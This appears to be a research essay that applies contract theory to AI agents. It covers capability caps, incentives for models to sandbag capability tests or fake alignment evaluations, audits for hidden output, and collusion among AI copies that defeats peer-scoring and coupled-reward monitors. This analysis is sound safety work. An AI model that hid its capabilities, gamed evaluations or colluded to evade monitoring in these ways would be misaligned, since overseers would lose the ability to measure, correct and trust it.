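If the designer announces these caps, the strongest agent will score 2/3 instead of 1. This raises its cap from 0.5 to 0.667 and reduces its expected loss from 0.333 to 0.193. The designer's expected loss from that agent rises from 0.083 to 0.096, but it would be 0.167 if the designer had left low-scoring agents uncapped.

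To find the best common cap a, consider raising it slightly. This affects only agents with c above a. For each of them, the designer gains when θ is above the cap, because the action gets closer to θ, but loses when θ is below the cap, because the agent overshoots by more. The net gain per unit is (1 − a)² − b², so the best cap is the one at which this averages zero among the affected agents:

(1 − a)² = average of c²/4 for c between a and 1 = (1 + a + a²)/12

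This simplifies to 11a² − 25a + 11 = 0, and the solution between 0.5 and 1 is about 0.597.

| Policy | Designer's expected loss |
|---|---|
| No caps | 0.0885 |
| Caps only for agents that score above 2/3 | 0.0885 |
| Full-information caps, with stronger agents scoring 2/3 | 0.0726 |
| Common cap of 0.597 | 0.0709 |
| Full-information caps, if agents scored honestly | 0.0700 |

Capping only high scorers is no better than having no caps, because every agent the caps would restrict can avoid them by scoring lower.

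The common cap gets about 95% of the benefit of full-information caps. It is tighter than the designer would like for agents with c between about 0.60 and 0.81, and too loose for stronger ones, but these errors are small. The designer loses little from hidden capability here, partly because in the model, doing slightly too much is no worse than doing slightly too little. If the highest actions included attacks on other companies' computers, the designer could lose far more from the strongest agents' extra freedom.

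### Not knowing how bias varies with capability

Nobody knows what b(c) looks like for real AI systems. Bergemann and colleagues mention that more capable systems might converge on human values, but also consider that they might be more misaligned. A developer that wrongly assumes convergence would give its most biased systems the most freedom, and even accurate test scores wouldn't reveal the mistake.

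Capability also need not determine bias, since two equally capable systems could have been trained differently. Suppose the agent has c = 1. If its bias is known to be 0.3, the best cap is 0.7. If the bias is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5, the average is still 0.3, but the best cap is about 0.64, because the harm from overshooting grows with the square of the bias. If neither the agent's actions nor its capability were limited, the designer's expected loss would be the square of the mean bias plus the variance of the bias, which is 0.09 in the first case and 0.13 in the second.

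In this situation, evidence about bias is more useful than another capability test. But while an agent can't fake a high score on a capability test, it may be able to fake a good result on an alignment test. When Bergemann and colleagues study unknown bias, they let every type of agent claim to be any other. Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI*, tested 11 reasoning models for behavior such as deception and gaming evaluations, and detected it at rates from about 14% to 73%. Newer generations had much lower rates, but the researchers suggest these models may be getting better at recognizing tests.

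### Safety frameworks as incentive schemes

Several AI developers publish rules that tie safeguards to capability. Bergemann and colleagues interpret these rules as public commitments to base permissions on test scores, and quote versions from 2024 and 2025. Under one of these rules, Google DeepMind allows general release of a model only after a governance body has approved the safety case for each critical capability level the model has reached.

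Anthropic's rules used to fit this reading better than they do now. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version paired capability levels with required safeguards, and Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough, and recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety instead. An agent can no longer look up which safeguards a high score would trigger, but it can still tell that a high score won't loosen its limits.

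The incentive to underperform is probably greatest for AI systems that could sabotage their developer's work. Anthropic recommends that developers make the case that such systems won't make a later catastrophe much more likely through sabotage. When the risk is merely plausible, this argument can "rely heavily on capability limitations". Later it might include restrictions, monitoring, and tests showing that the systems can't carry out sabotage unnoticed. A system that hides its skill at sabotage therefore makes the argument easier and may face fewer restrictions. That skill includes subterfuge, so the systems most capable of sabotage may also be the best at hiding it. Anthropic doesn't guarantee that it can always meet its own recommendation, partly because AI systems may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing".

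Other safeguards give the agent less reason to care about its score. If a model can significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic's measures include classifiers that block dangerous requests and security against model theft. These mainly restrict users and thieves. Trusted users can get exemptions from the classifiers, but the model gets nothing for revealing the capability. A model indifferent to what its users can do would have no reason to underperform on this test, though one that wanted to be as useful as possible might have a reason to.

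Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is harder to avoid by failing a test. A model crosses it if it could replace the company's whole research staff at competitive cost, but Anthropic will also consider the threshold met if AI progress doubles in speed and automated research is probably the cause. To prevent that, an agent would have to do less useful research throughout its deployment. It would then lose whatever it gains from delivering that work, and the developer might notice the shortfall.

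OpenAI (2026) said in May that its *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks. Under the framework's second version (2025), as Bergemann and colleagues quote it, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after internal evaluations and expert assessments, it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had a "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 1, confirmed that level and said that it required stronger safeguards.

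The August announcement also suggests a way to weaken the incentive. If a developer applies safeguards whenever it can't rule out a capability, a low score helps the agent only if it convinces the developer that the capability is absent. A developer that knew a strong agent could fake the score would not be convinced. At its limit, this approach treats every model as if it might be the strongest, which amounts to a common cap.

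In the model of Bergemann and colleagues, the only drawback of a common cap is that it blocks useful actions, but real safeguards also require computing power and staff. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the compute overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. Few developers would want to accept that overhead for a model that seems harmless.

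These costs also give the provider a reason to prefer low scores. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* raises the possibility that bad actors will train models to subvert dangerous-capability tests. If a regulator sets the rules and a provider runs the tests, the provider is the agent in this model. It can miss a capability by testing less thoroughly, as easily as an AI system can hide one. The regulator would then have to make sure that the provider gains nothing by doing so.

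Developers can instead make access depend on evidence of alignment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes sandboxing models during research, testing their alignment and monitoring them closely when staff use them, and adding protections against misuse and misalignment when the public uses them. If alignment tests decide how much freedom an agent gets, the agent benefits from seeming well-behaved and has less to gain from seeming weak.

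Later that month, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such limits could create an especially strong incentive to sandbag if developers used tests to enforce them, because a system that wanted to become more capable would have to look less capable than it was.

### A reward for showing capability

Under the developers' frameworks described above, a high capability score can bring an AI system restrictions but no benefit. A developer could change this by rewarding the agent for revealing what it can do. One objection is that developers test for dangerous capabilities in order to limit them, so rewarding those capabilities with more access would defeat the purpose of the tests.

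When bias rises with capability, the objection is right about access, and the optimal-cap result supports it, since looser caps for stronger agents would only make things worse. But honest scoring requires only that the agent not lose by scoring well. A common cap already ensures this, so high scores don't need to be rewarded with more access.

A separate reward also lets the developer tighten the cap for strong agents without giving them a reason to hide their capability. This reward could be free, such as a training score. In the example with b(c) = c/2, the strongest agent loses 0.140 by accepting a cap of 0.5 instead of 0.667, so a separate reward worth at least 0.140 to the agent makes it willing to score honestly. Agents with c between 2/3 and 1 need smaller rewards.

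The test still matters because it keeps weaker agents from claiming the reward. An agent with c = 2/3 would lose only 0.094 from the tighter cap, so it would accept the strongest agent's terms if it could pass the test.

The reward may not be worthwhile, though, if providing it involves any loss to the designer. In the example, getting honest scores at the full-information caps would require an average reward of 0.039 per agent but reduce the designer's expected loss by only 0.0009 compared with the common cap. The common cap would be better unless the designer's loss from providing the reward were less than about 2% of the reward's value to the agent. A developer might still accept a larger loss than this to learn what its system can do, because the answer could also affect its security, its research plans and what it tells governments.

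The reward also has to be something the agent wants and expects to receive. Experiments with payments have so far given little sign that current models work for money. Compute that the agent can use as it likes is a kind of access, so a donation to a cause the agent chooses would be safer, though it would reward the agent only if the agent cared about the cause.

Training the model to score well on a hacking test may make it a better hacker. Bergemann and colleagues treat capability as fixed, so in their analysis a reward can only change what the agent shows. In practice, any prize for demonstrating a dangerous skill also gives the agent a reason to acquire it. The developer could reduce this problem by rewarding only skills the agent had before the prize was announced, but then it would need to know which skills those were.

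## Checking for concealed output

A firm that suspects its research agent of hiding analyses can run an audit to look for them. Audits take staff time or compute, so the firm would rather not run them every day, but it has to run them often enough that the agent can expect to do worse by hiding an analysis than by handing it over.

Suppose concealment is worth g to the agent. The firm audits with probability a, and an audit finds hidden output with probability d. If the firm finds the output, the agent loses g and also a penalty P, which can be anything else of value that the firm takes away. An agent that conceals therefore keeps g with probability 1 − ad and loses P with probability ad. It does at least as well by being honest if

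a ≥ g/(d(P + g))

Let g be 20 and d be 0.8. If P is 30, the firm needs to audit half the time. If P is 5.6, the rent the stronger agent earned on the best menu, the firm needs to audit 98% of the time. If P is zero, the formula gives 125%, so no audit rate is high enough. Even with an audit every day, an agent with nothing to lose would get away with concealment one day in five, for an average gain of 4.

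Limited liability makes this a practical problem, because the firm can only take back what the agent would otherwise have. The rent in the earlier menus costs the firm money, but it also makes audits effective if the agent can forfeit it. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) traces a similar idea to Gary Becker and George Stigler, who proposed in 1974 to pay law enforcers enough that collusion would not be worth the risk. On the best menu, however, the weaker agent just breaks even, so it has no rent to lose. If the relationship continues, the firm could also penalize the agent by withholding future work.

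Instead of auditing, the firm can pay the agent 20 more for delivering the output. Auditing is cheaper only if each audit costs less than d(P + g), which is 40 units when P is 30 and about 20.5 when P is 5.6.

False alarms make audits less effective. An honest agent working on a hard dataset can look as if it is hiding a day of work. If one audit in ten wrongly accuses an honest agent, then with P = 30 the firm needs to audit 54% of the time instead of 50%. The honest agent loses an average of 1.6 to false accusations, and if it was only just willing to accept the terms, the firm must compensate it for that loss.

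Even perfect audits of output have limited value when productivity is also unknown, because a stronger agent could still pose as a weaker one by making less. In the two-type example with λ = 1, audits that exposed every hidden unit would raise the firm's average from 25 to 33.3, so they would be worth at most 8.3 units a day.

### Costly verification and costly falsification

*Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) presents the classic model of auditing. In the model, each person's income depends on luck, and only that person knows the amount unless someone pays to verify it. Townsend used the model to help explain why so many contracts are simple debt.

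Suppose the research agent's output varies by chance and the agent reports it each day. On days when the firm doesn't verify the report, the agent must hand over the same amount whatever it reports, since otherwise it would choose the report that let it hand over the least. The firm therefore demands a fixed amount and verifies only when the agent claims to have less. When the firm verifies, it takes whatever output it finds, as a lender takes what is left in a bankruptcy.

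If output is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 and verification costs 40, the firm does best by demanding 60. It then verifies on the 60% of days when output falls short, and has 18 left on average after paying for verification. Demanding 50 or 70 would leave it with 17.5. This assumes that output depends only on luck. An agent that had to work for its output would have little reason to produce any on a day when it expected to fall short of 60, because the firm would take it all.

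Verifying every shortfall can also be wasteful. In the earlier example with P = 30, auditing half the time deters concealment as well as auditing every day. Economists who extended Townsend's approach found that the principal should generally audit some reports at random and reward agents whose reports turn out to be true. Suppose the firm promises a bonus of 24.4 to any agent that passes an audit. An agent with a rent of 5.6 then has 30 to lose, so the required audit rate falls from 98% to 50%. The bonus costs the firm 12.2 on average, because the firm pays it only on days it audits. Here, though, the bonus saves money only if an audit costs more than 25.6, and at that price the firm would do better to pay 20 for the output directly.

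A principal with several agents may be able to check only some of them. *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024) considers a principal who divides a good among agents that each want as much as possible, as a firm might divide compute among research agents. In the best mechanism, the principal randomly audits selected agents and deliberately departs from the ideal allocation. These departures reduce what an agent can gain by lying, so the principal needs fewer audits.

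In 1989 the economists Jeffrey Lacker and John Weinberg studied costly falsification, where the agent can misrepresent what it has but loses something by doing so. A retention value below 1 works like such a loss, which is why the agent's share only had to be at least λ.

The cost of hiding may also rise with the amount hidden. Suppose each hidden unit is worth as much to the agent as a unit of payment, but hiding x units costs the agent x²/40. If the agent's share is 0.5, it makes 50 units and hides 10, and the firm keeps 20 of the 40 it receives. The firm does best by offering a share of about 0.58. The agent then makes 58.3 units and hides 8.3, and the firm keeps 20.8. The firm should tolerate a little concealment, because stopping it completely would require letting the agent keep everything.

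### Inspection contracts for AI work

In these examples, the firm looks for hidden output. It could instead check how the agent did the work. Ezra, Leonardi and Russo (2024), in *Contracts with Inspections*, study a principal who can pay to inspect the agent's action. If the inspection shows that the agent did not take the agreed action, the principal withholds the agent's pay but imposes no other penalty.

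In one example, success is worth 1 to the principal. Hard work costs the agent 0.35 and always succeeds, light work costs 0.1 and succeeds half the time, and doing nothing succeeds one time in ten. Inspecting whether the agent worked hard costs the principal 0.1. Without inspections, the principal has to pay 0.5 to get hard work, and keeps 0.5. If it inspects every time, it can pay 0.35 and keep 0.55 after the cost of inspecting.

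Random inspections do better still. The best terms are to pay 0.375 and inspect one time in three, which leaves the principal with 0.592. Ezra and colleagues propose paying 0.35 and inspecting three times in seven, which would leave the principal with 0.607. But under their own formula, the agent would then earn more by doing nothing (0.02 on average) than by working hard (zero).

The principal is not allowed to pay only when it inspects. Otherwise, it could inspect one time in a thousand and pay 350 each time. The agent would still break even on average by working hard, and the principal would spend almost nothing on inspections. In practice, few agents would accept such risky pay, and few principals could afford the large payments.

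*Clause for Concern* (Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues) studies a principal who gets a first impression of the result for free and can pay for a second opinion. It shows that paying for the second opinion can use up the whole surplus. Suppose good work is worth 2 to the principal and costs the agent 1. The first impression reveals nothing, and a second opinion costs 1. To get good work, the principal has to pay 1 to the agent and 1 for the opinion, which leaves no surplus. Seeking the opinion only some of the time, at random, wouldn't help if the principal used it only to withhold pay. If the principal sought it half the time, the agent would need twice the pay, so the principal would spend 2 on pay and an average of 0.5 on opinions, for a total of 2.5.

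*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to AI providers. A customer pays for answers from a strong model but can't see which model produced them, so the provider can save money by running a weaker one. Here the provider is the agent, and it withholds computation.

Their first test used answers to 805 prompts from AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares models' answers with those of a reference model. The provider could run GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini or GPT-4o. The customer could check for free whether an answer was longer than 250 characters, and could pay $0.30 to have a person judge whether it was better than the reference model's answer. The researchers assumed that a better answer was worth $2 to the customer.

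Under the best contract, the customer inspects only short answers and pays $0.47 for each one that beats the reference. The customer pays $0.03 for each long answer without inspecting it. Under these terms, the provider runs GPT-4o, and the customer is left with an average of $1.00 per answer, 14% more than under the best contract that doesn't adapt to the first signal.

In their data, GPT-4o writes short answers 11% of the time, compared with 10% for GPT-4o mini and 21% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. No payment based on length alone can make GPT-4o the provider's best choice, because any bonus for short answers large enough to make it more profitable than GPT-4o mini would make GPT-3.5 Turbo more profitable still. Paying by length alone can get the customer GPT-4o mini, whose answers are worth $0.88 on average. Inspecting every answer costs too much, at $0.30 each. Inspecting only the short ones costs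 about 3 cents per answer, averaged over all answers, and gets the customer GPT-4o.

Under this contract, the provider receives about 5 cents per answer and spends less than half a cent running GPT-4o. Nearly all the payment is rent, because the measures only weakly distinguish one model from another.

The advantage remained when inspection costs were five times higher or five times lower. When Saig and colleagues resampled the prompts 100 times, the adaptive contract was strictly better about 90% of the time. However, the $2 value is only an order-of-magnitude guess, and the provider in their setup chooses only which AI model to run.

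The second test used SWE-Bench, a set of software bugs to fix. The customer checks the results on two bugs and can then pay to check eight more. GPT-5 fixed 65% of the bugs, while GPT-5 mini fixed 59.8% at about an eighth of the cost, so the provider has a strong reason to substitute the smaller model. If the customer could check only one bug, it would have to pay an average of almost 11 times GPT-5's cost to make GPT-5 the provider's best choice.

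The customer should run the extra checks after two successes if they are cheap, and after two failures if they are more expensive. With GPT-5, two successes happen about 42% of the time and two failures about 12%, so checking after two failures requires far fewer checks. If the checks are expensive enough, the customer should skip them.

Saig and colleagues also show that when the customer can commit to random inspections, there is usually no best contract, because the customer can always save a little more by inspecting less often and paying more after each inspection. A best contract does exist if an inspection can only reduce the provider's pay, or if the customer can't commit to an inspection rate. In one numerical example, inspecting by a fixed rule costs the customer a total of 6.6, including pay. Random inspections reduce this to 6.375 under the first restriction and 6.315 under the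 second.

### When the auditor also responds to incentives

A firm may use another AI system to do the checking. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* that a supervising AI agent faces the same difficulties as a human principal. The agents below it have information that it doesn't, and checking their intermediate work takes significant resources.

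The audit formula at the start assumes that the firm sticks to its audit rate. An auditor that chooses for itself will audit only when it expects to gain. Agarwal and colleagues model a "solver" that can give a good or bad answer and an auditor that can check it. Let Ω be what the solver gains from a bad answer, and L what it loses if the auditor catches it. The auditor earns R for a catch, pays C for each audit, and loses F if it audits a good answer. In equilibrium,

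chance of an audit = Ω/L

chance of a good answer = (R − C)/(R + F)

Suppose Ω is 20, L is 40, R is 10, C is 1 and F is 2. The auditor checks half the answers, and 75% of answers are good. Doubling L, the solver's penalty, to 80 halves the audit rate to 25% but leaves the share of good answers at 75%. If the share were higher, the auditor would do better not to check, and the solver would then have no reason to give good answers. Doubling R, the auditor's reward for a catch, to 20 raises the share of good answers to 86%.

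AI systems that learn gradually may not settle at this equilibrium, so Agarwal and colleagues adjusted the rewards during training. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model, one as a solver and the other as an auditor. The solver either wrote a program or declined to answer, and the auditor could write a test meant to expose an error. A separate algorithm chose among eight sets of rewards based on how well each had worked so far.

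Wrong programs fell from 61.9% of all the solver's responses to 28.6%. The final rate was 52% lower than with the best alternative training method, which ended at 59.8%. On a separate set of 400 coding tasks, the rate was 56.75%, compared with 84% for a model trained with a fixed reward for correct code. Each method had only one training run, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

On the separate tasks, the solver declined to answer much more often than the model with the fixed reward and solved fewer problems in total. For a firm worried about withholding, this side effect matters as much as the improvement. The solver also scored lower on the researchers' own measure of overall value. When the researchers trained another solver without an auditor and rewarded it for declining, it ended up declining almost every task. Penalties for bad output can therefore lead to less output,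 and the results don't show how many of the declined tasks the solver could have done.

The checker may also have aims of its own. In one example from Bergemann and colleagues, a weak monitor learns a stronger agent's bias and then decides how to control the agent. As in their model of permissions, the designer's loss is the square of the error in the agent's action. Suppose the agent's bias is 0.3 and the monitor's is 0.1. If the monitor can only approve or reject the agent, it approves, and the designer loses 0.09. If it can set the agent's rewards, it steers the agent to the action the monitor prefers, and the loss falls to 0.01. But if the agent has no bias, letting the monitor set rewards raises the loss from zero to 0.01. Bergemann and colleagues also construct a limited set of reward schedules that leads the monitor to remove the agent's bias without adding its own, and the designer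 needs to know only an upper limit on the monitor's bias.

### Other agents as a yardstick

The firm can compare an agent with others instead of inspecting it. In 1985 the economist Andrei Shleifer proposed regulating local monopolies this way and called the method yardstick competition. The regulator sets each monopoly's price according to the costs of similar monopolies, so a monopoly that cuts its own costs keeps the savings.

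Suppose the firm runs two copies of the research agent, each with k = 100. Each copy keeps its output but owes the firm an amount equal to half of the other copy's output. Kept output is worth as much to the copies as payment (λ = 1). A copy's own output doesn't affect its debt, so each makes the efficient 100 units. It owes 50 and bears a cost of 50, so its net gain is zero. The firm collects 50 from each copy, the same as under the full-information benchmark, without needing to know k. If both copies had k = 50, each would make 50 and owe 25.

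The firm needs to know what each copy makes. A copy acting alone gains nothing by hiding its output, because hiding it would only reduce the other copy's debt.

If the copies collude, each takes into account that its output adds to the other's debt. They do best together by making 50 units each. The firm collects 25 from each, and each nets 12.5 after production costs. The firm and the agent would get the same with a flat share of one half, so the yardstick leaves neither worse off. But if the copies can also hide output, they can each make 100 units, show none and owe nothing. Each then nets 50 and the firm gets nothing.

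Agents that collude have to trust each other. If one makes the agreed 50 units and the other makes 100, the first loses 12.5 and the second nets 25. Two human managers in this position might each expect the other to cheat. Identical copies of an agent may not have this problem, because if each expects the other to reason exactly as it does, both may choose 50 without communicating.

Using different agents makes such collusion less likely but the comparison less accurate. Suppose one agent has k = 100 and the other has k = 80. The weaker agent can net 40 before paying its debt, but it owes 50, so it refuses. If the firm reduced each agent's debt to 40% of the other's output, the weaker agent would break even, the stronger one would keep 18, and the firm would collect 72 in total, compared with 90 if it knew both productivities.

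### Scoring agents on each other's reports

Comparison can also help when the firm has no output to measure and must rely on reports. In 1988 Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed that if bidders' private information is correlated, an auctioneer can use each bid to check the others and, under certain conditions, capture the whole surplus. Bergemann and colleagues use this idea in the earlier example, where a designer with free rewards can bring about any outcome if the agents hold different beliefs about one another.

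In their scheme, the designer knows what each type of agent would believe about the other agents, so a report of type implies a prediction of what the others will report. The agent's score is

2 × (probability the prediction gave to the actual reports) − (sum of the squares of all the predicted probabilities)

An honest report gives the highest expected score. A lie lowers that score by the sum of the squared differences between the agent's true beliefs and the beliefs the lie implies. The designer multiplies the score by a number large enough that this loss outweighs any gain from lying. The designer also adds a reward that cancels the agent's own interest in the recommended action, and an unlimited penalty for any other action.

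In one example, each of two agents is either type H or type L. Half the time both are H, and otherwise one is H and the other L. The designer wants both agents to act only when both are H, but each agent would always rather act. An H agent thinks there is a 2/3 chance the other is also H, while an L agent is certain the other is H. An H agent expects a score of 5/9 if it is honest and 1/3 if it lies, and an L agent expects 1 if it is honest and 7/9 if it lies. Each agent therefore tells the truth if it expects the other to.

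That expectation is the weak point. If the agents agree to report H every time, each scores 7/9, compared with an average of 2/3 for honesty. But each could then score more by switching to L, so they would need a way to enforce the agreement. A second false pattern needs no enforcement. If one agent always reports L and the other always reports H, the first scores 1 and the second 1/9, and either would score less by changing its report. In both cases the designer gets the right action only half the time. Bergemann and colleagues show that honesty is an equilibrium, but don't try to rule out dishonest equilibria like the second pattern.

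Identical copies are an even harder case. Suppose the firm runs two copies that both have k = 100 or both have k = 50, and scores each on how well its report predicts the other's. If both have k = 100 but report 50, their reports match, so they score the same as if both had been honest. Each copy then earns a rent of 12.5, the same as a single agent posing as the weaker type. If only one copy told the truth, it would score lower because its report wouldn't match the other's.

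The scheme is also hard to fund when rewards are costly. Crémer and McLean's auctioneer must be able to charge bidders when the other bids are unfavorable to them, which limited liability rules out. A firm that must pay for positive scores out of its output but can't collect on negative ones could easily spend more than it gains from honest reports.

There is some experimental support for a form of peer scoring that doesn't require the designer to know the models' beliefs. According to Bergemann and colleagues, Qiu and colleagues (2026) scored language models' answers against one another, using an expert model to predict how one model's answer should relate to another's. Training on these scores recovered most of the accuracy that models had lost when researchers fine-tuned them to deceive, and it worked better when the models under test were larger relative to the expert. However, the experiment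 tested answers to questions, which is a different problem from getting a model to reveal what it can produce.

### Coupled rewards

Bergemann and colleagues also propose rewards that make each agent's best action depend on what the other does. Two agents observe the same fact θ, and the designer wants both actions to match it. The designer doesn't know the agents' biases, but knows that the biases pull in opposite directions and how they are related. An agent that knows its own bias can work out the other agent's from that relationship.

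The simplest case is when the biases are opposites, such as 0.3 and −0.3. The reward is then a penalty for disagreement, and the designer can choose how steep to make it. If each agent loses 4.5 times the square of the difference between their actions, one chooses θ + 0.03 and the other θ − 0.03. The designer's total loss falls from 0.18 to 0.0018, and a steeper penalty would bring it closer to zero. The penalty keeps the two actions close together, and because the biases are equal and opposite, both actions end up near θ.

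When the biases differ in size, an equal penalty would make the agents' actions converge on a point away from θ. The designer has to penalize disagreement more heavily for the agent with the larger bias. Suppose one bias is always −1/3 of the other, and the actual biases are 0.3 and −0.1. With the right penalties, both actions end up within 0.02 of θ, and the designer loses 0.0008, compared with 0.10 without the rewards.

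Collusion removes much of this benefit. If the two agents choose their actions together to maximize their combined payoff, it no longer matters to their choice which of them bears the penalty for disagreement. They settle near the average of their biases, at about θ + 0.1, and the designer loses 0.020. This loss is smaller than it would be without coupled rewards, but 25 times larger than if the agents acted separately.

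Identical copies of an agent defeat the scheme without colluding. If both have a bias of 0.3, both choose θ + 0.3 and never incur a penalty for disagreement. Bergemann and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that one bias falls as the other rises. They leave open how to couple rewards when the biases have no such fixed relationship, which is probably the usual situation for a firm choosing among AI models.

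## Keeping promises and dealing repeatedly

A research agent that delivers ten analyses today shows the firm how much it can produce. If the firm will use that knowledge to set harsher terms tomorrow, the agent has a reason to deliver only five today, even if today's terms alone would make ten worthwhile. Economists call this the ratchet effect. In 1980 Martin Weitzman modeled it with planners who raise a factory's target after a good year. In 1985 Xavier Freixas, Roger Guesnerie and Jean Tirole let the planner revise its terms strategically as it learned about the factory. In 1988 Laffont and Tirole studied a regulator that could bind itself for only one period at a time.

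### The same menu on two days

Suppose the firm offers the two-type menu on two days in a row. The agent's k is 100 or 50 with equal probability and stays the same on both days. Undelivered output is useless to the agent, and both parties value the two days equally.

A firm that can bind itself does best by offering the one-day menu twice and ignoring on day 2 what it learned on day 1. It earns 33.3 a day, or 66.7 in total.

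A firm that can't commit to its day 2 offers in advance will base them on what the agent chose on day 1. If the agent took the larger option, the firm offers it 50 for 100 units, which only covers its cost. If the agent took the smaller option, the firm offers it 25 for 50 units. A stronger agent can therefore earn 12.5 on day 2 by posing as the weaker one on day 1. To get the stronger agent to take the larger option, the firm has to add that 12.5 to the day 1 payment for 100 units, which rises from 55.6 to 68.1.

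| Policy | Firm earns on day 1 | Firm earns on day 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm binds itself to the one-day menu | 33.3 | 33.3 | 66.7 |
| Agents separate on day 1 and the firm uses what it learns | 27.1 | 37.5 | 64.6 |
| One offer for both agents on day 1, menu on day 2 | 25 | 33.3 | 58.3 |

Knowing the agent's type earns the firm 4.2 more on day 2, but getting the agent to reveal it costs an extra 6.25 on average on day 1. The firm ends up 2.1 worse off because it is free to change its terms.

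A court that enforces contracts doesn't fully solve this. Suppose the firm signs a contract for both days and the agent turns out to be the weaker one. The contract for day 2 pays 11.1 for 33.3 units, which leaves the firm 22.2. Both parties would rather replace it with a contract that pays 26 for 50 units, which nets the agent 1 and leaves the firm 24. No court will stop a change that both of them want. But a stronger agent that expects the change has more to gain from posing as the weaker one. Even if the firm can hold the new payment down to 25, its total falls back to 64.6. To earn 66.7, the firm has to be able to refuse a change that would benefit both parties.

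A firm that can't commit to future terms sometimes earns more if the stronger agent reveals itself only some of the time. Suppose three more days follow day 1, all under one set of terms that the firm chooses after day 1. The firm earns 127.1 over the four days if the stronger agent always reveals itself, and 128.0 if that agent does so 73% of the time and otherwise takes the smaller option. The agent is willing to choose at random because both options are worth the same to it. Since an agent that took the smaller option might be a strong one, the firm later asks weaker agents for 44 units a day instead of 50. This reduces what a strong agent gains by posing as a weak one, and therefore what the firm has to pay in advance. With only one later day, the firm earns more if the stronger agent always reveals itself.

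The advance payment can also become large enough to attract a weaker agent it isn't meant for. Suppose the firm tests one copy of the agent on day 1 and runs four copies on day 2, and the first copy values the others' rewards as its own. If the first copy revealed k = 100, the four copies would lose 50 in total, so the larger option on day 1 has to pay 105.6. A weaker agent that can make those 100 units at a cost of 100 would also take the larger option, gain 5.6, and turn down the harsher terms on day 2. Both types then make the same choice, so the firm can't tell which one it has. A capability test before a wide release has much the same structure, since one test result sets the terms for every copy.

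A firm that deals with many agents has a reason to keep its word to each of them. Ekmekci, Maestri and Wei (2024), in *Turning the Ratchet*, study a principal that can offer only one-period contracts and is tempted to revise them once it knows an agent's type. All the agents can see any revision, and they stop revealing information after a broken promise. If the parties are patient enough, the agents either never reveal their types or all reveal them, one after another. As in the two-day example, the best contracts pay an agent well when it first reveals its type and then gradually reduce this reward.

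In the running model, a firm that doesn't honor the menu can cut a stronger agent's pay from 55.6 to 50 a day, which gains the firm 5.6. But for each other agent that then refuses to reveal its type, the firm earns 25 a day instead of 33.3. The threat of such refusals works only while some agents still have something to reveal. A thousand copies of one AI model share a type, so once one copy reveals it, the rest have nothing left to reveal. For the threat to work in that case, the firm would have to worry about how its next model will behave.

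### Findings that only the agent can see

An agent may also learn something during a project and keep it secret. In *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings*, Li (2026) studies a principal who hires an agent for a project that may be good or bad. In each period, the agent either works at a cost of 1 or secretly shirks. Work can produce a success, which everyone sees and which ends the project. It can also produce a finding, such as a promising microscope reading, which only the agent sees and which proves that the project is good. The agent has limited liability.

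In Li's numerical example, a success is worth 8 to the principal, and the project has a 75% chance of being good. Each period of work has a 50% chance of success if the project is good and 10% if it is bad. On a good project, it also has a 10% chance of producing a finding. An agent that works without a success or a finding becomes more pessimistic, putting the chance of success at 40% in the first period, 34% in the second and 27% in the third. The principal wants an agent without a finding to give up after three periods, and an agent with one to continue until it succeeds.

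If everyone could see findings, the principal would promise 3.68 for a success in any of the first three periods and cut this bonus to 2 after a finding. In the third period the chance of success is 27%, so 3.68 just covers the cost of working. The earlier bonuses must be just as high, because an agent that shirked at the start would stay optimistic and expect more from the later bonuses. After a finding the chance of success is 50%, so a bonus of 2 covers the cost.

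When only the agent can see findings, these terms give it a reason to hide them. An agent that reports a finding in the first period just breaks even from then on. If it hides the finding and works for the higher bonus in the next two periods, it expects to net 1.26. Li's no-concealing constraint requires that reporting a finding be worth at least as much to the agent as hiding it.

Li derives the best terms from these in three steps. First, the principal raises the bonuses that follow a report until reporting is worth exactly as much to the agent as hiding. Second, the principal stops asking for reports, since the raised bonuses cost the same as paying 3.68 in the first three periods whether or not the agent reports anything. Third, the principal cuts the first two bonuses, because the agent now has more incentive than it needs to work early, when a finding lets it earn more in the remaining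 periods.

| Terms | Bonus in period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Later | Agent's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public findings (the bonus drops to 2 after one) | 3.68 | 3.68 | 3.68 | 2 | 0.616 |
| Private findings, level bonuses | 3.68 | 3.68 | 3.68 | 2 | 0.677 |
| Private findings, best bonuses | 3.57 | 3.61 | 3.68 | 2 | 0.618 |

The principal does just as well without reports because it can gain from a report only by paying the agent less afterwards, and an agent that can hide its finding will not accept less. The agent's knowledge still affects how long it works, since after the third period only an agent with a finding will continue for a bonus of 2. Li compares this to the US National Institutes of Health, which uses progress reports to decide whether a project continues but generally sets each year's funding in advance.

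In this example, secrecy lowers the principal's payoff by only about 0.002 per project, because the agent rarely gets a finding without also succeeding. In other cases, the principal responds to secrecy by ending the research earlier, which can leave both worse off. Requiring proof doesn't help, because it stops the agent from inventing findings but not from hiding them.

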